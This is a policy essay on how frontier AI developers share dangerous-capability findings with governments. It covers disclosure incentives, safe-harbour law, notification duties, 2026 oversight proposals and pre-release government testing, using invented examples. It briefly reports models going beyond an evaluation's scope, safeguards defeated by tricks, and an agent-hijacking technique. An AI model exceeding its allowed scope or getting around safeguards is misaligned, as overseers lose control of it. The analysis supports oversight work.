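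Real companies rarely do this calculation. Their engineers have a view about p, while their lawyers mostly see K, which the company bears even if the alarm proves false. Some employees will want to warn the hospitals whatever the consequences for the company. The rule still helps work out what a law would change and whether the change is large enough to matter.

K can also be much larger than a legal bill. Hersman says the US government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the trigger was a narrow way around the safeguards, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Regardless of how officials learned of that weakness, other developers that find a similar one now have to consider that they could lose their best product for 18 days. Hersman thinks the episode left little trust between the two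 sides.

### Leaving it to a rival

A developer has less reason to report a weakness if a rival may have found it too. Suppose two developers both know about the hospital weakness, and telling would cost each of them $8 million instead of $20 million. If only one of them knew, it would tell, because its $12 million gain would exceed the cost. But if the first developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the second will tell, its own warning adds only 40 percent of the $10 million saving, or $4 million. With the $2 million it gets back, its expected gain is $6 million, which is less than the $8 million cost.

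With these numbers, each developer does equally well by telling or staying silent when it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will tell. If both tell with that probability, there is a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6) that the government hears from neither. An official who knows that two companies have the information may wrongly feel safer than one who depends on a single company.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, under some conditions, parties who lose something by disclosing information reveal less when others reveal more. An additional informed party can then leave the listener worse off. If parties instead lose something by concealing information, each reveals more when the others do. This is a reason for the law to increase what companies lose by hiding a risk, as well as reduce what they lose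 by disclosing it.

Free-riding can also undermine a standing arrangement among companies. In a 2003 paper, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled firms that share information about computer security. Sharing can benefit all the firms because each reaches the same level of security for less money. But each firm does even better if it uses what the others provide and contributes nothing, and without some incentive to keep to the agreement, the firms spend too little on security.

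Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2005. In their model of competing firms, sharing security information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable where customers can easily switch between products. Frontier developers seem to be in such a market, since a business can often replace one company's model with another's. But the result may not apply to findings about dangerous capabilities. Telling a rival how to fix a weakness in its network helps it protect itself, while telling it that a training method produces a model that is very good at hacking may also teach it the method.

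### Laws that make telling expensive

Antitrust law is the main legal worry when developers talk to one another. It forbids competitors from fixing prices or dividing up a market, and private meetings between rivals can look like preparation for either. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which enforce it, tried to ease this worry in a 2014 joint statement, which Hersman cites as a precedent for well-designed sharing. She also suggests having a central body hold anonymised data so that companies don't have to exchange it directly. Some safety messages will still be awkward because they also reveal commercial plans. If Heron's developer warns rivals that it is holding the model back until June because of what it can do to hospitals, they also learn the release date.

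Companies worry about liability no matter whom they tell. If the developer tells an official that Heron's safeguards fail against a certain trick, it creates a dated record of what it knew, which a victim's lawyer could later use in court. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, companies' chief lawyers commonly advised against sharing threat information before 2015, and fear of lawsuits and antitrust cases held companies back even when it was unfounded. A developer's fear may also be exaggerated, because its test reports and emails already show what it knew, and a court can usually order it to hand them over.

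Information that a company gives a government agency may also reach others, because journalists and competitors can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the company has to rely on the agency to recognise them and, if necessary, defend the exemption in court. Trade secret law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. If Heron's skill comes from an unpublished training method, the developer needs written promises of confidentiality before it explains the method to officials.

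Of these laws, export controls make it hardest to share findings about biological, chemical and nuclear risks. They restrict the transfer of technical information that could help someone build a weapon, and a good report on a dangerous capability may contain such information. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people work in the same office. Hersman points out that a developer could face civil penalties or prosecution for passing on a controlled finding. That risk can discourage developers from telling the people whose job is to protect the public.

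Uncertainty about the law adds to all these drawbacks of sharing. The Frontier Model Forum, which has its own legal arrangements for sharing among its members, warns that ambiguity about what companies may share can undermine information sharing. A legal opinion on a finding may take a week, and if the finding concerns an attack already under way, sharing it may do almost no good by then.

### The safe harbour in the 2015 Act

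A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects those who share information in good faith from stated penalties. The main American example for this purpose is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers information that helps identify an attack or a security weakness ("cyber threat indicators") and defensive measures against them.

The Act, as published in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, addresses several of the risks of sharing. Companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators for cybersecurity purposes. Giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, and agencies must not release it in response to public-records requests. Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator as the Act requires.

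The law sets out a fairly narrow way to share. A company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. When it shares electronically with the government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits, except for follow-up messages and messages to its own regulator. A developer that first emails its finding to the testers at CAISI, in the Commerce Department, may not have that protection.

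The antitrust exemption does not allow companies to exchange prices, customer lists or information about future competitive plans, so it probably would not cover Heron's release date. An agreement among developers to delay their models would be even riskier.

The Act's largest gap is in the subjects it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and that its definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control equipment. The table shows how the Act would probably apply to five findings about Heron, though no court has settled the doubtful cases.

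| What the developer has found | Does the Act protect sharing it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses used by a gang that attacks companies with Heron's help | Yes | They help to identify an attack |
| A flaw in a water company's control software | Probably | It is a security weakness, though the Act does not name such equipment |
| A trick that gets Heron to ignore its safeguards | Arguable | It may count as a way to defeat a security control |
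| Thousands of accounts questioning Heron in order to train a copy of it | Arguable | The definitions do not mention this kind of copying |
| A trial in which Heron helps novices with a step towards a biological weapon | No | The danger is not a cybersecurity threat |

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks (the copying in the fourth row), according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) also recommend making the protections clearly apply to AI developers and to weaknesses specific to AI. Neither change would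 help with the biological finding in the last row, which needs a different safe harbour and probably some relief from export controls.

### Is the Act in force?

As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse and revived it for short periods, once retroactively. The retroactive extension was part of a funding law that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026, and it covered the period from the original expiry to 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the latest extension in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, and his November article, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, confirms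 that the protections last until 11 December.

The dispute in Congress is about online speech and has little to do with threat information. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Much of his anger is directed at the cybersecurity agency CISA, which has the same initials as the Act, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the two. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 business groups had asked for a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill contained one.

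The lapses offer a rough test of how much the safe harbour matters. The Congressional Research Service warned that without it companies might share less and the market for some cybersecurity services might collapse. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as it did. But it suggests that established partners don't stop sharing as soon as their legal protection becomes doubtful. New developers may be more sensitive to that doubt, because they have no habit of sharing and their lawyers are more cautious.

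Legal protection has not been enough to make companies share. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, describes the Homeland Security channel as underused even before the Act first expired. The causes it lists include continuing fears about liability, the Act's narrow scope, too much low-value information, and too little useful material from the government in return. Mitch and colleagues also found many federal sharing platforms that industry hardly used or that did not improve the quality of threat information.

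In the decision rule, the Act lowered K, but R remained close to zero for many companies. R may have fallen further since. Daniel said CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts to its staff and funding. The Act also doesn't solve the free-riding problem, because it gives federal agencies no power to withhold their own warnings from companies that contribute nothing.

### Should regulators be able to punish on shared data?

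The Act's most contentious protection bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. Agencies may still use it to inform general rules about information system security. Police and prosecutors can use it against certain crimes, such as computer fraud and espionage, and against specific threats of death or serious economic harm.

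Supporters of such a bar argue that the regulator gives up very little, because companies punished for what they volunteer will soon stop volunteering anything, leaving the agency with no information and nothing to penalise. Hersman wants firewalls of this kind around her proposed threat centre, covering punitive action by both regulators and police. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that companies will limit what they say in a discussion if joining it can trigger a reporting duty. Aviation regulators have long protected people who report their own mistakes for much the same reason.

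A company could use the protection to escape the consequences of its own negligence. Suppose Heron's developer learns in January that a simple trick defeats the model's safeguards, but decides that the repair is too expensive. In June a journalist starts asking questions, and the developer quickly tells the government about the weakness. If regulators can then no longer act on it, the developer is protected even though it gave the warning five months late.

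The Act guards against some of this. It protects only lawful activities, leaves other reporting duties and whistleblower protections in place, and lets agencies use the same facts if they obtain them lawfully another way. It also shields the company from lawsuits over sharing the information, but a hospital could still sue over the bad safeguards. Protecting only lawful activities helps less than it might, however, because few rules specify how good an AI model's safeguards must be. A regulator with only a general power over unfair business practices might have to argue about whether leaving the trick unfixed was lawful.

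It can also be hard to prove that evidence came from another source. American prosecutors have this problem with witnesses who testify under a promise of immunity. An appeals court overturned the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced other witnesses. A regulator who reads the developer's June message and then inspects its safeguards in July will face a similar suspicion that the message led to the evidence.

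In the invented example from earlier, the effect of a safe harbour depends heavily on what it covers. If it covers only the act of telling, it might cut K from $20 million to $10 million. The developer's gain from telling is still $12 million, so it now tells. If the safe harbour also excuses the weak safeguards, it might halve the developer's own loss, F, to $100 million. The gain from telling then falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 million plus $2 million, or $7 million, which is less than K, so the developer stays silent.

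The broader version would also discourage repairs. Suppose a $15 million repair would remove the risk. With F at $200 million and a 10 percent chance of an attack, the repair saves the developer an expected $20 million, so the developer makes it. With F at $100 million, the expected saving is only $10 million, so the developer doesn't make the repair, even though it would prevent $200 million of expected harm to everyone.

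The better rule therefore protects a company's report to the government but still allows the company to be punished for the conduct it reports. It should also have a deadline, which the 2015 Act lacks. If the rule protected only reports made within 30 days of a company first learning of a weakness, the developer that waited from January to June would lose its protection. A deadline would cause some arguments about when a company "learned" of a weakness, particularly if the first sign was an odd test result that only one engineer had noticed.

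Protection in one country also has limited value to a company that operates in several. The American prohibition applies only to American authorities, so it would not stop the EU AI Office from acting on a finding passed on by the US government. UK AISI and CAISSI are easier to confide in than a regulator, but a developer will still want to know who they may share its findings with.

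## What governments can learn before there is a product

Officials can follow much AI research without a company's help, because researchers publish papers, code and test scores. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments lacked information detailed and timely enough to govern AI well. It proposed that governments pay for continuing measurement of AI research, its uses and its effects, and contract some of the work out. For example, they could analyse published papers to see which countries are strong in which areas.

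Test scores can give a more direct warning. Suppose an official records the best published score on a test of finding software flaws every six months, and gets 12, 18, 27 and 40 percent. The score has grown by about half each time, so it will reach about 60 percent in another six months if the trend holds. The official doesn't need to know anything about a particular model to advise the national cyber agency to prepare.

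However, the official sees only what developers publish. If they usually publish scores five months after measuring them, the best private score may already be about 56 percent when the official sees a published score of 40 percent. The test may also measure the wrong thing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) often miss important capabilities.

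Companies also seem to be publishing less about how they build their models. Their share of the most-cited papers has fallen since 2022, and they rarely release training code. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on how much they disclose, gave them an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The questions also changed, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

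Companies disclose much of what they share about a model only when they release the product. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models to advance their own AI research before releasing them to the public. An official who relies on public sources may know nothing about a model during those weeks or months of internal use.

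### Duties to notify

Governments have tried to learn about models earlier by requiring companies to report on them. The table compares three of these requirements, one of which no longer exists.

| Duty | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developing, or intending to develop, a model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Training plans, security, who holds the weights, results of safety tests | The federal government, under rules from the Commerce Department | "On an ongoing basis"; no fixed date in the order |
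| EU AI Act | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it |
| California's SB 53 | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use of a model above 10²⁶ operations, at a company with revenue above $500 million | A summary of the assessment | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |

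President Biden signed the American order in October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industry's role in national defence. It covered "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. Companies had to report their training plans and the results of tests for such dangers.

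Nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order used computing power as a temporary substitute. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days. Clusters run well below full speed, and at 40 percent of it the training would take 29 days. A list of clusters therefore gave officials a fair idea of where the next reportable model could come from.

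In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The executive order of June 2026 did not restore the duty to report, and the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the 2026 order as one of a series of voluntary approaches.

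The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and companies can notify the Commission very early, because they reserve chips months ahead and usually know before a training run starts how much computing it will take. But the Commission mainly learns that Heron exists and roughly how much computing went into it, and might not learn for months that Heron can break into networks. It is also unclear how far the duty to notify applies to models that a company keeps for its own use, because the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market.

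The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that companies must address the risk of models getting around internal oversight.

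The developer then sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, through a secure portal linked from the office's page for these filings, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The word "any" gives the developer considerable freedom. It must follow its own framework, but because it wrote that framework, it can lawfully choose a few easy tests and summarise them accurately. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law, unless it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

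Lawmakers weakened this part of the bill before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that took internal-use assessments out of the public disclosures, replaced them with confidential summaries, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The office must limit the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. State officials may share incident reports and certain employees' warnings with the federal government, but the law does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. The federal government's AI testers, who could judge the summaries best, may therefore never see them.

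Quarterly reports are also slow. If a discovery is equally likely on any day of the quarter, the average wait for the next summary is about 45 days, and the longest is three months. SB 53 mentions written updates between summaries "as appropriate", but sets no deadline for them. Companies must report critical safety incidents faster, but few early findings would qualify.

### Proposals to see inside the laboratory

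Several 2026 proposals focus on how much AI companies use AI to build their next models. Automated research could give governments less warning because each generation of models would arrive sooner. If a developer needs six months to produce a better model, an official who receives quarterly reports gets two per generation, but only one if AI halves the development time. If AI takes over all the research, the result may be full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human involvement.

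*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), a blueprint from a US advocacy group, would require developers to file confidential reports with the federal government on the automation of their research, every quarter and whenever that automation changes materially. The blueprint would also let the government ask the courts to halt a model's development or internal use if other safeguards failed to prevent a serious threat. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the disclosure plan in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

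Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made embedding outside evaluators in AI companies one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would also have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and the government could block either activity if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

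Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei thinks the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation.

Amodei's plan leaves open how much officials would see. Companies would share key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators", so a company might comply without telling any official. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress is more specific. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to involve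 more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies more on outside assessors. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine internal deployments of highly capable models, how developers monitor those models, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, then report their findings to CAISI. Developers would also share some of their own measurements. OpenAI also wants CAISI to test the most capable models before public release, without the power to block their release.

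| Proposal | What an official would see | When | Could the government stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Confidential filings on how far AI has automated the developer's research | Every quarter and after a material change | Yes, through the courts |
| Amodei | Possibly the developer's risk assessments, and whatever embedded evaluators pass on | From the start of training or internal use | Yes, after a defined administrative process |
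| OpenAI | Outside assessors' findings and some of the developer's measurements | Periodically, with no interval specified | Not under the blueprint |

Federal legislation could also end California's reports. In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes that Congress write the common requirements of state laws into federal law and then override state rules on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this sequence as the first of the blueprint's three parts. The blueprint builds on SB 53, but its minimum requirements do not include regular reports to the government on internal use. If Congress adopted only those requirements, officials would have to wait for the outside assessments.

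### A capability that no threshold catches

Computing thresholds work best when a larger training run is the main way to get a more capable model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out that developers now have other ways. They can improve a model's scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, or use more computing power when they run it.

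Suppose Heron's developer also has an older, smaller model called Wren, which took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. On 10 March an engineer writes a program that sets 300 copies of Wren to work on the same problem and has them check one another's answers. On 24 March the copies take over a practice replica of a hospital network, which a single copy of Wren has never managed. The company plans to start selling the system on 5 May. Nobody has trained Wren any further, so its training total has not changed.

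None of the three notification duties would reliably bring this to an official's attention. Executive Order 14110 defined dangerous models partly by what they could do, but its temporary threshold would have excluded Wren. Wren is also below the EU threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would first have to find out about the hospital test. SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold but not the computing used to run the model, so Wren is not a frontier model and the developer does not have to send California a summary. Even if Wren were large enough, a developer that filed on 15 March might not file again until 15 June, which would make the warning time minus 41 days.

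The proposals of 2026 do better, but each could still miss Wren. The filings that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants concern the automation of AI research, which is a different skill from breaking into a hospital. Under OpenAI's plan, an assessor would probably notice the system if a visit fell in the 42 days between its discovery and its sale. If visits are randomly timed, the chance of one falling in that period is about 12 percent with one visit a year and about 46 percent with one a quarter.

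Embedded evaluators have the best chance of catching the risk early because they are already inside the company. If one of them sees the test log on 26 March and finishes an assessment on 9 April, the 72-hour rule in Anthropic's draft bill would require a report to the Commerce Department by 12 April, 23 days before the sale. But the 72 hours start only when the evaluator finishes the assessment, and the rule requires no report if the evaluator considers the danger serious but not imminent. A company could also bury the log among thousands of others.

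Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends selecting developers for review instead of individual models. A law could identify those developers by revenue and computing power, then require them to report any dangerous new capability in any system they run. *The Closing Window* also calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware. With a 14-day deadline, officials would hear about Wren by 7 April. Someone would still have to define "dangerous" clearly enough for an engineer to recognise it, which is much harder than counting operations.

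### Noise, leaks and expertise

Early reports will include many false alarms. Suppose officials receive test results for 205 capabilities, five of which are dangerous. If the tests flag 80 percent of the dangerous capabilities and 10 percent of the harmless ones, officials get 24 alarms, only four of them real. Delaying a product over every alarm would be foolish. If officials instead repeat the tests on those 24, with the same error rates and independent errors, they end up with about three real alarms and two false ones, but miss about two of the five dangerous capabilities overall. Errors are rarely independent, because a badly designed test tends to fail in the same way twice, so the second test should use a different method.

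Officials need time to repeat a test, which is a reason for developers to report a finding early rather than wait until they are sure of it. Officials who receive a finding eight weeks before release have time for a second test, but if it arrives two days before, they can only trust the first result or ignore it.

Leaks are a more serious problem because these reports describe unreleased products and possibly ways to cause harm. An embedded evaluator with access to almost everything could also reveal far more than a leaked summary. But officials often don't need the most valuable details. They can prepare hospitals for Wren without the engineer's program, but they need to know what kind of network Wren broke into, how often it succeeded and when customers will get it.

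Developers may also worry that a leak about automated research will make rivals hurry. OpenAI, by contrast, warns that a lack of shared measurements could increase competitive pressure. Both effects seem possible, since a company may cut corners to catch up whether it learns that a rival is ahead or wrongly imagines it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes making more of the information public by having developers publish regular reports on their overall risk, which would let independent researchers look for mistakes that officials miss.

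The objection that officials may not understand what they receive is partly right today. California's reports go to an office that mainly prepares for and responds to emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the emergency office. Embedded evaluators could help by explaining findings to officials. But Anthropic's draft would let companies pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and an evaluator who wants the contract renewed may still prefer to write a mild report.

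OpenAI accepts that the government should build up CAISI's expertise before giving it large new duties. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would put it roughly level with UK AISI. Until officials have that expertise to draw on, a short report that names an engineer they can call may be more useful to them than a long one.

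## Government testing before release

A report on a model is only as reliable as the tests behind it, which the developer has usually run. Pre-release testing by an outside body gives officials their own evidence. The American and British governments both do this testing, but they need the developer's consent.

The table follows Heron through such a test, with invented details.

| Step | Who controls it | What happens with Heron |
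|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both sides | The developer signs a memorandum with the testing body a year earlier |
| Access | The developer | On 17 February the testers get two versions, one without safeguards |
| Testing | The testing body | Hacking tests run on an isolated network, and nuclear questions in a classified laboratory |
| Findings | The testing body, within secrecy rules | On 3 March the testers report a trick that defeats the safeguards |
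| Fixes | The developer | Engineers block the trick on 9 March, the testers get past the repair on 11 March, and a second repair on 16 March holds |
| Release | The developer | Selected partners get Heron on 19 March and the public on 16 April |

### From agreement to release

The American agreements began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025. The memoranda gave the institute access to new models before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward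 safety* reported that the Trump administration had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda to suit its own priorities, and that both companies continue under the updated versions.

The developer decides which version of a model the testers get. NIST reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these because they can't tell from the ordinary version whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely refuses to give it. Suppose the ordinary version helps with three of 100 dangerous requests, and the version without safeguards helps with 60. The first result measures how well the safeguards work. Officials who saw only that result would underestimate what a criminal could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model, which the second result measures.

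The testing body chooses and runs the tests. The May agreements allow work in classified settings, which some subjects need because the test questions themselves reveal sensitive information. For example, anyone who reads a question about whether Heron can solve a certain problem in weapon design learns that the problem matters. Hacking tests need a realistic network, and the testers must keep the model inside it, which they do not always manage to do. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August 2026 that models had gone beyond the scope of an evaluation begun on 25 July.

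Testers can report an ordinary software flaw directly to the engineers who will fix it, but they can share a classified finding only with employees who have clearance. Those employees might then have to ask colleagues to block a whole area of chemistry without saying which answer prompted the request. The colleagues would then block many harmless answers too, or argue that the request was excessive.

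The developer decides what to repair and whether to release the model. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a release, so testers who find a serious problem have to persuade the company, or another part of government that has legal powers, to act. It helps if the testers can try the repaired model. In the Heron example, the first repair stopped only the exact trick that the testers had reported, and they got past the repair in two days.

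### What published tests have found

In the best-documented American case, CAISI found two security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were "useless" to an attacker because of other safeguards. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, researchers then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents, which corrupts the background information an agent relies on, and could take over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

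This is good evidence for letting outsiders test the product themselves. If OpenAI had only sent CAISI a list of known flaws, it might have marked both flaws as harmless in good faith, because the danger appeared when someone combined them with a third technique.

Between May and August 2025, UK AISI worked with OpenAI to test the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Its testers tried to get past these safeguards, and OpenAI gave them non-public safeguard prototypes, as well as test models without protections. They worked in weekly rounds, which are better for improving safeguards than a single examination shortly before launch because the developer can change a filter and learn within days whether it still fails.

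Anthropic has also worked with both governments. It gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's June 2024 launch, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. NIST credits joint work by CAISI and UK AISI with security improvements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release evaluations.

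These accounts come mostly from the testers and the companies they tested, and companies are more willing to publish a flaw after they have fixed it. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. But that total seems to include tests done after release, and NIST does not say how many of them found anything serious. The published cases all describe repairs, and none describes a developer cancelling a model because of what government testers found.

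### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up another route for testing, focused mainly on hacking. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

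The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company training Heron might therefore not know how close the model is to the threshold, but the order lets developers ask the government during development whether a model meets the definition.

The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. If Heron tripled novices' success with a step towards making a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, the NSA director would have no reason under the order to designate it. CAISI's agreements are broader, but the order does not mention CAISI and only requires the other agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement soon after it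 appeared, while the White House was still working on the order. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer in the Obama administration who now works at the security company HackerOne, said that people would ask whether the government was reducing CAISI's role or redefining it.

The White House order lets developers give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that get a model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and the government helps choose them. Many reports describe the period differently. For example, Axios and Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, both count the 30 days back from public release.

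On Heron's timetable, the order's wording would let the government have the model from 17 February. If the 30 days ended at public release instead, officials would get it on 17 March, two days before the partners. If a flaw then took officials a week to find, thirty other organisations would already have the model.

The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered the government three days with Heron would still comply with the order.

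The order rules out using section 3 to create mandatory licences or permits for new models. Participation was voluntary in law, but companies might not have felt free to refuse after seeing the government act against Anthropic. Ten days after signing the order, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini.

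### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and kept it private. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials showed the final text to a larger group of companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so those companies are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The public knows about the framework through unnamed people who attended or heard about the discussions.

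*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who say that a covered model must be closed (the developer keeps its weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling industry "you know what I mean". This might work for the three or four companies that talk to officials every week, but a smaller developer would have to guess whether its model is covered.

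The framework does not cover open models or restrict them after release. This is a serious gap, because finding a flaw before release is especially valuable when a model's weights will be published. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced open models from China. A voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese companies. Nolan reports that American companies that publish weights don't know whether they may submit their models, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

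Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers then examine nearly the same product the public will use, and they don't waste time on early weaknesses the developer has already removed. However, the developer can do much less about a bad result at that stage, because retraining a finished model may take weeks.

During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's own staff might have to stop or restrict their use of the model. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which most testing schemes don't cover, and a company that relies on its newest model for coding could lose much of that use for up to a month. It is unclear from the reports whether the restriction applies to every copy of the model or only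 the one under review.

### Should the rules be secret?

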